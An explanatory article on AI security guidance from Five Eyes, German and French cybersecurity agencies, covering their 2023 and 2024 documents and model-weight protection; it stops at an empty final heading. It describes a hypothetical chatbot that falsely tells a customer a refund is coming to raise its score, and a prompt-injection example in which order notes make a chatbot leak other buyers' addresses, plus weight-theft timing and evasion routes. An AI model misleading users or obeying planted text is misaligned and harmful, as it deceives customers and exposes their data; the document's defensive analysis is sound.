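# AI security guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries and Europe

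## The agencies and how they define a threat

A cybersecurity agency is a national body that defends computer systems and advises others on defending theirs. Since 2023, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, have published guidance on securing artificial intelligence (AI). Germany's and France's agencies have too, sometimes in the same documents. The guidance is for AI developers and the companies and public bodies that use their systems, and it covers how to stop an attacker from stealing a system, corrupting it or using it against its owner. Much of it applies older computer-security practice to AI. Some recent documents also cover AI systems that cause harm without being attacked. This is an unusual subject for a security agency, and the usual vocabulary of intruders and targets doesn't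 fit it well.

### Who the agencies are

Outside the United States, each of the Five Eyes agencies sits inside a signals intelligence service, which gathers intelligence from electronic communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) is part of GCHQ. The government formed the centre from parts of GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5, and its stated mission is to "make the UK the safest place to live and work online". The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which answers to the defence minister and describes itself in *Who we are* as a modern intelligence agency. Its aim, according to ASD's *Cyber security*, is to "make Australia the most secure place to connect online".

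The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) opened in 2018 within the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's foreign signals intelligence agency, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment 101*. *About the Cyber Centre* says it works to "keep safe the information and systems that Canadians rely on every day". New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) dates from 2011 and is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which says it leads the country's signals intelligence. NCSC-NZ's *Mō mātou Who we are* gives the agency's vision as a country "where good cyber security happens everywhere, all the time, by everyone".

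The United States has two agencies in this field, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is not an intelligence service. Its stated mission is to "understand, manage, and reduce risk to our cyber and physical infrastructure". NSA is an intelligence service and also describes itself as a combat support agency of the Department of War. It breaks foreign codes and defends American systems to "gain a decisive advantage for the nation and our allies", according to its *Mission & Combat Support*.

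In September 2023 the NSA set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which has since led some of the main joint documents. The US government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center is therefore now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and "SI" in recent American guidance means AI. Its place in the NSA may also change, because the agency is reorganizing its directorates into five mission centers, including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. The unit is housed in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose fate was still unclear in September 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*).

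Neither of the two European agencies is an intelligence service. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sits within the interior ministry, according to its *Organisation and structure*. BSI's *Our mission statement* gives the agency's objective as "the secure use of information and communication technology in government, business and society". France's ANSSI reports to the General Secretary for Defence and National Security, who assists the prime minister (ANSSI, 2023). France keeps its offensive cyber operations outside ANSSI. ANSSI's *What we do* states that the agency's purpose is to "develop and coordinate, across government departments, the nation's protection against cyberattacks".

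The guidance starts from an adversary, a habit that probably comes from computer security as a discipline more than from any agency's parent body. Intelligence services do have close experience of foreign attackers, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* advertises a "hacker mindset" as one of the center's strengths. But ANSSI has no espionage role, and its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into three parts that all involve an attacker: the security of AI systems against attack, the use of AI by defenders, and the use of AI by attackers.

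### How joint guidance comes about

Joint guidance is non-binding advice that one or two lead agencies draft and several publish under their names. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is typical. The NSA's center led the work, and six partners co-published it: CISA, the FBI and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. It built on two earlier joint documents (NSA, 2024). The lead varies by document. In December 2025, NSA announced that it was "joining" CISA and ASD's ACSC on guidance for AI in operational technology (the computers that run factories, power plants and other physical equipment).

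AI companies can also help shape the guidance that addresses them. The 2023 guidelines for secure AI development list several large AI companies as contributors. Canada's Cyber Centre works directly with AI vendors and takes part in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking ability so that they can secure their software. The centre says this contact helps it track where the technology is going (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026). Industry involvement should keep the advice workable, and it also gives companies some say in how demanding the advice is.

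The documents address quite different audiences. The NSA wrote its April 2024 guidance for organisations that run AI built by someone else, specifically owners of National Security Systems (government systems that handle classified or military matters) and defence contractors. It added that the advice would suit anyone who brings AI into a managed environment. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes agencies addressed a statement to senior decision-makers. Such statements are short, and the agencies add detail for their own countries. Two days later, the Cyber Centre published a list of measures for Canadian organisations, which included patching promptly and testing their incident response plans.

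None of this guidance is binding by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US standards institute NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, describes its ten practices as voluntary, and NSA (2026) could only "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. Some agencies do have legal powers. Germany's BSI explains that it can set binding security standards for federal authorities, and it also supervises operators of critical infrastructure. ANSSI certifies products and monitors compliance with rules. These powers come from national law, and signing a joint document does not extend them.

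Guidance carries more weight when others write it into a statute, technical standard or contract. The April 2024 document relies on contracts. According to MeriTalk, it tells organisations to require a threat model from the main developer of any AI system they deploy. A large enough customer can enforce that requirement.

### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a company runs a language model on its own servers and uses it as a chatbot to answer customers' questions on its website. The company has connected the model to its customer records so that it can look up an order or start a refund.

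Information security protects three properties of such a system. *Confidentiality* means that people cannot read information they aren't allowed to see, such as another customer's address. *Integrity* means that nobody tampers with data or systems, including the orders and the model. *Availability* means that the service stays up, even if somebody floods it with requests. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. For the chatbot, it might include a fraudster who tries to get card details through the chat window and a rival who tries to get the model with an administrator's stolen password.

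An attack with the stolen password would work against any computer. *Adversarial machine learning* refers to attacks that exploit weaknesses peculiar to machine-learning components, and the chatbot is vulnerable to several. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives both the company's instructions and the customer's words as text. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the company trains its chatbot further on old customer conversations, an attacker could stage a few hundred conversations that give a false number for the refund hotline.

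*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A slower way to take a model's abilities is *distillation*, which means asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned in an advisory that AI companies based in China were distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale.

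Two principles of defence recur throughout the guidance. *Secure by design* means that makers build security into their products and take responsibility for it, instead of leaving it to customers. For the chatbot, primary responsibility falls on the model's developer and the software vendor. *Zero trust* is an architecture that grants no user or component access by default and checks each request. The records database would check that the customer in the conversation was entitled to a file before releasing it, even though the request came from the chatbot, an internal system.

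### Theft, a planted instruction and a false answer

If a thief gets into a company's server and copies a chatbot's weights, the chatbot keeps working as before and no customer notices. This is a failure of confidentiality, and the familiar remedies are to give fewer people access, secure the server better, and set an alarm for large outgoing transfers.

An attacker can plant an instruction in an AI system without breaking into it. For example, an attacker orders a pair of socks and writes in the delivery notes that the chatbot should add the addresses of the last ten buyers to its next reply. When the attacker later asks about the order, the chatbot reads the note and follows the instruction. The attacker exploits a weakness in how the model treats text, using a text field open to the public, without changing the model's weights or stealing a password.

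The chatbot can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the developer has trained it to end as many conversations as possible without a complaint. A customer asks for a refund, the payment system does not respond, and the chatbot says that the money is on its way. The customer leaves satisfied, and the chatbot's score goes up. Nobody asked the chatbot to mislead anyone, no secret has leaked, no intruder has altered a record, and the service is running. The company has no attacker to list in its threat model. Harm that a model causes without an attacker is *model behaviour risk*, and the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents of May 2026 covers some forms of it.

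*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the clearest official distinction between a cybersecurity incident and what it newly terms an "SI control incident". US law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly as something that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. In an SI control incident, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through tools with little human intervention) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so an action that results from prompt injection or a deliberately built backdoor counts as instructed. A control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, can lead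 to a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target, as when an agent breaks into another firm's computers without being instructed to.

On that definition, the socks order is a cybersecurity incident. The false refund message is harder to classify. It might be a control incident if the company had forbidden such promises and one false promise counted as "significant". The definition is plainly meant for larger incidents, since the NSA's announcement gives as examples agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data out, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. Human intruders do all of these things too. The definition no longer requires an attacker, but the harms listed are mostly ones an attacker would cause.

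One practical reason for that is that many security controls work whatever the cause. *Key Practices* begins its technical advice with least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. A chatbot that can open only the current customer's file will not leak ten addresses, whether or not an attacker told it to. Least privilege would not prevent the refund message, because the chatbot's task is to talk to customers. Only testing what the model tells people and checking it against what happened to the money would catch that message.

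The NSA's definition of AI security is inconsistent. The center's page first defines it as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which would include a chatbot that misleads customers. The next sentence narrows the task to protection from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", which would exclude that case. NIST has begun to address attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It published a report on both after a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's general incident response guidelines as future work.

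### The main documents

The table lists the main documents by date. The dates for the 2024 ANSSI recommendations, the zero trust principles and the bill of materials (a machine-readable list of what an AI system contains) come from ANSSI and its *Jointly led international publications*. ANSSI's listing dates *Building trust in AI* to February 2024, which is a year too early.

| Date | Document | Lead author | Co-signers | Audience |
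|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | NCSC-UK, with CISA | Agencies from 18 countries in all | Providers of AI systems |
| 15 Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, Cyber Centre, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | National Security System owners and defence contractors that run AI built elsewhere |
| 27 Sep 2024 | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* | ANSSI | None | Organisations that deploy generative AI |
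| Jan 2025 | UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI, later the basis of a European standard | UK government, with NCSC-UK | None | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| 7 Feb 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | ANSSI | Partner agencies abroad | Users, operators and developers of AI |
| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | Organisations that train or run AI systems |
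| 11 Aug 2025 | *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* | BSI and ANSSI | None | Builders and operators of systems based on language models |
| 3 Dec 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and ASD's ACSC | NSA and others | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| May 2026 | Guidance on AI agents | Five Eyes agencies | Joint document | Organisations that adopt AI agents |
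| 13 May 2026 | *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* | ANSSI and partners abroad | Joint document | Makers and buyers of AI systems |
| 22 Jun 2026 | Five Eyes statement on AI and cyber risk | Leaders of the Five Eyes agencies | Joint document | Senior decision-makers |
| Oct 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | NIST | NSA, CISA | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents |

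## The 2023 guidelines for secure AI development

On 27 November 2023, Britain's NCSC, the US agency CISA, and 21 other agencies and ministries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the oldest document in the table. The 20-page document covers a system's whole life, from the decision to use AI to the system's decommissioning. Some topics that get a paragraph here, such as stolen models and untrusted suppliers, later got their own documents.

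### Origins

The British government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where the attending governments signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, linked the guidelines to the summit, where participants had stressed a secure-by-design approach. CISA announced that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, "not just frontier models", and the text defines AI as machine learning of any kind, so the guidelines also cover systems such as spam filters. China signed the Bletchley declaration but was not a party to the guidelines, as SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) noted.

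The two events were less than four weeks apart, but much of the guidelines' content is older than either and goes back to NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). The agency developed these principles by red-teaming, or playing the attacker, against a generic machine-learning workflow instead of a particular product, so that the advice would apply to many kinds of data and algorithm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the agency wrote them partly because nobody can check a model's behaviour on every input it might receive, since there could be billions. The agency suggested techniques for finding poisoned training data only as a last resort, because researchers had tested most of them only in academia.

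Most of the 2022 themes reappear in the guidelines: understanding how a model can fail, vetting suppliers and keeping track of assets. Minimising an adversary's knowledge gets much less emphasis. In 2022 the NCSC had warned that revealing the open-source model behind a product helps attackers, who can practise on the public model and then use the same attack on the product. The 2023 guidelines prioritise "radical transparency and accountability". The two aims are compatible if the transparency is mainly towards customers and about security flaws, but a company that reads both documents has to decide for itself how to balance them.

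The guidelines credit seventeen outside contributors. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The rest are research bodies: RAND, the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two Stanford centres, one of them for AI safety. Several of these companies helped with a document that places the main responsibility for security on companies like them. The published text does not show who proposed what.

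### Seventeen guidelines in four stages

| Stage | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise staff awareness of threats; model the threats to the system; design for security as well as function and performance; weigh security when choosing a model |
| Secure development | Secure the supply chain; identify, track and protect assets; document data, models and prompts; manage technical debt |
| Secure deployment | Secure the infrastructure; protect the model continuously; prepare for incidents; release responsibly; make it easy for users to do the right things |
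| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor the system's behaviour; monitor its inputs; update securely; share lessons learned |

Much of this guidance would suit any software company. For instance, programmers worried about technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, long before language models existed. The guidelines that are specific to AI, or that work differently for AI, need more explanation.

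*Threat modelling* comes early because the other choices depend on it. A provider works out what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if an AI component failed or was compromised by an attacker, and records its decisions. The 2022 principles suggest starting by supposing that the model's error rate suddenly jumps, then asking how anyone would notice and what the rest of the system would do. The shop might realise that nobody would notice its chatbot's errors until customers complained, and that it therefore needs a check outside the chatbot.

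*Imported models* can carry program code that runs when somebody loads them, because some model file formats hold code as well as data. This danger is less obvious because people tend to think of a model file as data alone. The guidelines cite a demonstration for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, in which harmful code is placed in a part of the model where its maker can add their own code. Loading the model then lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The agencies therefore want developers to treat imported models as untrusted third-party code, scanning the file and opening it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in reach. Software packages used with a model need similar care. NCSC describes a package named chatgpt-api that contained code to steal users' credentials. Scanning for hidden code would not reveal that somebody had trained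 a model to misbehave, because that fault lies in the model's weights.

Hashing lets users check that a model file hasn't been altered on its way from the developer. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights changes the string. The agencies ask developers to compute and share hashes of model files and datasets as soon as they have trained the model. The user then computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. An attacker who can swap the file may be able to swap the published hash as well, so the guidelines also mention digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, so a model whose training data was poisoned before then would still pass the check.

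*Controls on the query interface* address attackers who never obtain the model file but may still be able to copy the model's abilities by distillation, or recover some of its training data with well-chosen questions. The guidelines call for controls that detect and prevent this, but leave the choice of control to the provider. One option is to return less detail in each answer. An attacker trying to copy a fraud detector learns more from "97.3 per cent likely" than from "suspicious", and the agencies advise against showing potential attackers unnecessary detail. Honest users often want that detail, and the 2022 principles treat this as a trade-off. For protecting the weights themselves, the 2023 guidelines offer little beyond standard security practice and access controls. The NSA's 2024 guidance goes much further.

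*Logging* helps investigators reconstruct an attack. Providers record prompts and other inputs, within the limits of privacy law. In the socks order described earlier, the planted instruction was in the delivery notes, so the shop would find it only if the log held the text that the chatbot retrieved as well as the text that customers typed. Such a log accumulates customers' private details, so the agencies class logs as sensitive data that need their own protection. They also want vendors to give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge.

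Two of the guidelines' shorter items have become more important since 2023, as companies have given models more to do. The first is that providers should restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, such as amending files, and add fail-safes outside the model if necessary. The second is that providers should treat major updates like new versions, test them again and let customers try them in advance, because a change to a prompt can alter a system's behaviour as much as a change to its code.

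### Who answers for security

The guidelines apply the secure-by-design principle and make the provider of an AI component responsible for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain, whereas software makers have often disclaimed liability for flaws in their products. These users include companies that build someone else's model into their own product. If a shop builds a chatbot on another company's model, for example, the model's developer is responsible to the shop for the model's security, and the shop is responsible to its customers for the chatbot's.

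The agencies reason that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. A shop using a developer's model, for example, cannot see what data the developer used, and could do little about a flaw in the model if it found one. A fix by the developer also protects every business that uses the model. According to Tech Wire Asia (2023), Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, said publicly that individual users could not be expected to carry the risk alone.

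The provider builds in what protections it can and makes the most secure setting the default or, ideally, the only option. Users have to opt in to riskier capabilities after the provider explains them. If the provider cannot remove a risk, it must tell users that they are accepting it and advise them on safe use.

That last provision is a large exception. In 2023 nobody had a complete fix for prompt injection, so a model developer could comply by warning the shop and giving it some advice. The shop would then bear the remaining risk, much as it would have under the old arrangement, except that it would know about the risk. The shop should also examine the security of any outside model provider before signing up and, for critical systems, have an alternative ready in case the provider falls short.

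Responsibility in this sense is not legal liability, and the guidelines give the shop no right to sue the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) points out that the US government's cybersecurity strategy called for a law to stop software makers from disclaiming liability. The guidelines follow the same thinking but do not create such a rule.

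### Model behaviour in the text

The agencies advise providers to release a system only after security evaluation, such as red teaming. They treat other tests, "such as safety or fairness", as out of scope, though their wording implies that developers run those too. Kevin Surace, the chair of the security vendor Token, told SiliconANGLE that the guidelines address bias in models and ways to identify AI-generated material, but the text contains no guidance on either.

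Several other passages do consider more than attacks. The most substantial is in the guideline on threat modelling, where the provider has to consider the effects on users and wider society if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". The guideline does not develop this idea, and its next sentence returns to AI-specific threats and cites MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. The agency probably had in mind the kinds of failure without an attacker described in the 2022 principles, where a model receives inputs unlike its training data or the world slowly changes until what the model learned no longer applies. The principles also warn that a model cannot be relied on to report its own rising error rate.

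The guidelines' criteria for choosing a model include the ability to "align, interpret and explain your model's outputs", for debugging, audit and regulatory compliance. "Align" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety research, where alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The guidelines advise that a simple, transparent model may be better than a large one that is hard to interpret.

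The reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety. This is weak evidence of the agencies' views, because the paper is one of about a dozen entries on AI development, its description is a single line, and the guidelines include a disclaimer that references are not endorsements. A passage on assets is slightly stronger evidence, as it lists assessments of a model's "potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes" among the things a provider should track and protect. The agencies evidently knew that developers were testing for dangerous abilities, but their own concern was that an attacker might get the results.

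The guidelines only partly address the chatbot's false refund message. A good threat assessment would include the risk of the chatbot misinforming customers, and the documentation could list it as a failure mode. Guardrails on the chatbot's outputs might stop the message. But the tests most likely to reveal the problem before release are safety tests, which the guidelines don't cover. Monitoring would probably miss it too, because the guidelines have providers look for changes in behaviour that affect security, and this chatbot's behaviour has not changed since its training.

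The agencies allowed for failure without an attacker from the start, but they understood it as error or drift, in which a model does its job badly. Neither document describes a model that scores well by misleading people. The guidelines formally cover every type of machine learning, but the more detailed 2022 principles behind them exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score, on the ground that its development process is too different. This exclusion may be one reason for the omission, since reinforcement learning is where a model would most naturally learn to game its goal.

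Later researchers found similar assumptions in other security frameworks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They argue that most existing frameworks assume that control flow is predictable and that defenders can identify hostile inputs. Of the nine risk categories, the frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, where agents' plans vary unpredictably. A generative AI model drafted the threats and a single certified specialist did the initial review, so the exact scores should not be given much weight, but the criticism of the frameworks' assumptions doesn't depend on them.

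### Criticism and the agencies' reply

Security professionals mostly welcomed the guidelines, but without much excitement. SiliconANGLE called them a useful reminder, but also a collection of common sense that repeats "long-held general security precepts". In CPO Magazine's *US, UK Lead 18 Nations in Adoption of AI Security Guidelines*, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, said they would help organisations that did not know where to start, but not those that already had decent security. He complained that the text mentions prompt injection only once and omits misconfiguration and the risks of connecting models to tools.

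The count is right, and it is a weakness in a document about AI security published a year after ChatGPT. The other two complaints are overstated. The word "misconfiguration" is missing, but a whole guideline deals with secure default settings, and the advice to restrict a model's actions applies to tools. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, judged the guidelines more favourably in the firm's *News Reaction* (2023). Anley found specific actions in them and recognised problems that the firm was already seeing in practice, such as leaks of training data. Both views are partly right, because the guidelines identify real problems but on several of them, including the query interface, don't give enough detail for an engineer to know what to install.

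Repeating long-held precepts is also defensible because some of them were new to some machine-learning practitioners. The 2022 principles cite studies in which many practitioners were unaware of the weaknesses of their own algorithms, and note that data science courses do not always teach security.

The lack of enforcement is the more serious objection. In the Reuters article *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz described the recommendations as non-binding and mostly general, and noted that they avoid the harder questions of how people should use AI and how companies gather training data. Chris Hughes, an adviser at the software security firm Endor Labs who also held a fellowship at CISA, argued in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that security costs money and slows products down, and that people under commercial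 pressure "tend to not do what they're not required to do". Hughes thought the word "should" appeared 51 times, but it appears fewer than twenty times. Most of the guidelines are instead written as plain statements of what "you" do, which are no more binding.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Reuters that the agreement mattered because so many countries had affirmed that security comes before attractive features and speed to market. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* calls cyber security an "essential pre-condition" of AI safety, and according to the guidelines, privacy, fairness and reliability also depend on it.

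This is a good argument for security work, because if an intruder can alter a model after its safety tests, the results no longer describe the model people are using. The argument also explains why a security agency might leave safety tests to others. But security is only a precondition for safety, and a perfectly protected chatbot can still give customers false information about refunds. The argument also gives companies no reason to follow voluntary advice that their competitors ignore.

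Existing law could put pressure on companies to follow the guidelines. Many American state and federal laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and in 2023 what that meant for AI was largely unsettled. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that regulators might use the guidelines as a baseline. A company that ignored them could then have trouble defending itself after a breach, even though they were voluntary. Britain built on the guidelines more directly. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists them as the first stage of the work that led to the British code.

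### Reviews since 2023

At the launch, the NCSC and CISA committed to reviewing the guidelines regularly, but no revised edition appears to have followed by late 2026. In April 2026, the Australian agency's copy, ACSC (2023), still listed 27 November 2023 as the date of its last update. In August, AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, still carried the original introduction. The agencies may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, since its general advice has aged better than its single mention of prompt injection. They have published their newer thinking in separate documents.

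The NCSC announced a revised version of the principles underlying the guidelines on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* follows the guidelines' life-cycle stages and adds one for the end of a system's life. It covers large language models and includes prompt injection among the attacks that developers should know about. Reinforcement learning is still outside its scope.

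## Protecting model weights from theft in the 2024 deployment guidance

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines holds a copy of the weights that somebody could steal. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) was the first of the joint documents to give detailed advice on preventing this theft. NSA says it was also the first guidance from the agency's new AI Security Center.

The guidance applies to models that run on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". The shop in the earlier example could use it because it runs its chatbot on its own servers. A competitor that sends its customers' questions to an AI company's servers is outside the scope and holds no model weights that could be stolen.

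The NSA document expands on the deployment and operation stages of the 2023 guidelines. It also includes mitigations from *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre led, with agencies from ten other countries. The Australian guidance mostly consists of questions that organisations using AI should ask themselves, such as who has privileged access and what the organisation logs. It links two mitigations to model theft: login checks that a fake website can't defeat, and tight limits on privileged accounts. The NSA document keeps both and adds controls for the weights themselves.

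### Why the agencies single out weights

The NSA and its partners call weights "the essence of the AI system" because weights embody the computing power, the collected and processed data, and the improvements in algorithms that went into training. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives the same reason in nearly the same words. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might infer it from the weights.

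Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But very few people need to read the whole weights file, even if thousands use the model every day.

For many deployers, the main concern is how stolen weights could be misused, rather than the cost of training the model. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, whose stolen weights would let criminals work out how to evade it.

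### The controls and the attacks they block

The agencies want only a small set of privileged users to have access to the weights, with *two-person control*, meaning that any access must involve two of those users. This blocks a dishonest or blackmailed employee acting alone, as well as an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Two-person control doesn't cover the software that serves the model, which reads the weights without anyone's approval, so an attacker who takes over that software can bypass the control.

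*Encryption* makes the weights unreadable to someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup but doesn't have the keys. The agencies advise keeping the keys in a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device. Backups are a common weak point, and RAND cites attackers who got Uber's user data from copies in a less secure environment. The agencies therefore recommend keeping an encrypted archive copy of each release and storing its keys elsewhere.

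Encrypted weights can be exposed while a model runs, because they have to be decrypted first. In January 2024, researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let one program read another's private memory on the same machine, which might include weights. RAND proposes confidential computing, in which the processor shields data in use from the rest of the machine. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. The NSA guidance doesn't mention confidential computing.

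*Isolated storage* blocks an attacker who enters elsewhere, perhaps through a phishing email to the sales department, and then moves across the network. The agencies suggest a protected vault, a separate and highly restricted part of the network, or a hardware security module. Hardware security modules are hard to use for large models because of the models' size, and RAND recommended developing such modules for machine learning. Isolation is also difficult to maintain. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which are supposed to have no internet connection, found about 300 unintended communications a year.

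*Side channels* are physical traces of a computation, such as power use, radio emissions or timing. Many experts think they are too slow to leak a whole model. An encryption key is tiny, however, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside the room. Shielding the hardware therefore mainly protects the encryption. The agencies also advise disabling any communication hardware that the machine doesn't need, which removes some less obvious routes for data to leave. They ask for these hardware protections only "as feasible".

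*Minimal output* means that the query interface returns only what the task requires. The agencies say this is meant to inhibit "model inversion". The term usually means reconstructing training data from a model's answers, but RAND notes that in a Microsoft testing tool it means extracting weights. Both attacks are easier when the model's output is more detailed. A language model's most revealing output is the list of probabilities for every token it might produce next.

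### How long a theft takes

Large models take time to transfer. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

A chatbot sends out little data because its output is text. If a thousand customers use it at once and each receives 200 characters a second, the total is about 1.6 megabits a second. A thief using the full 100 megabits a second would raise outgoing traffic more than sixtyfold for nearly two days. Even a crude alarm on traffic volume should catch that, provided somebody has set one up and responds to it over a weekend.

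Many data centres have much faster connections. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes 27 minutes and may finish before the security team has read the alert. A thief could also compress each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the model's quality somewhat but cuts the file to a quarter of its size. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about six months but might pass for ordinary traffic. Someone could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, so network alarms have to be combined with control of physical access to the room.

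A hard limit on outgoing traffic is more dependable than an alarm because it works even when nobody notices the theft. If hardware limited the chatbot's server to 1.6 megabits a second, copying the weights would take 116 days and use all the capacity that customers need. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) agreed with the first group and made a hardware limit the last line of defence in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send.

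The NSA guidance has no such limit. It recommends network monitoring, firewalls that allow only approved connections, and a way to cut off all inbound connections in a major incident. It doesn't mention the volume of outgoing data, which is the clearest sign of this kind of theft.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone can also copy a model without accessing its weights. The Australian guidance calls this "model stealing" and gives the example of an insurer whose model quotes prices to customers. A competitor requests enough quotes to build an approximate replica, avoiding the development costs. The guidance links two mitigations to model theft, strong login checks and fewer privileged accounts. Neither would stop this competitor, who can request quotes as an ordinary customer.

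RAND separates two attacks that the Australian term combines. In *extraction*, the attacker tries to calculate the weights from the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary access have done this for the embedding matrix, one component of the model, in several OpenAI models. It is unclear whether anyone could recover a whole large model, and the opinions of RAND's experts ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Limiting the model's output to the minimum is a good defence against extraction because the calculation depends on precise numbers.

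*Distillation* imitates a model's answers without recovering its original weights. Keeping output to a minimum is much less help against it, because customers pay for the answers. A provider can still withhold the model's reasoning (the working it produces on the way to an answer), which is valuable training material, but this takes some care. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, potentially making distillation cheaper.

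Vaults, encryption and two-person control do not protect against distillation, which trains another model on the original's responses without taking its weights. The relevant advice in the NSA guidance is to authenticate users of the interface, watch for rapid or repetitive inputs, and monitor attempts to collect the model's responses in bulk. The guidance sets no limit on the number of queries per user.

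### RAND's security levels and a hostile state

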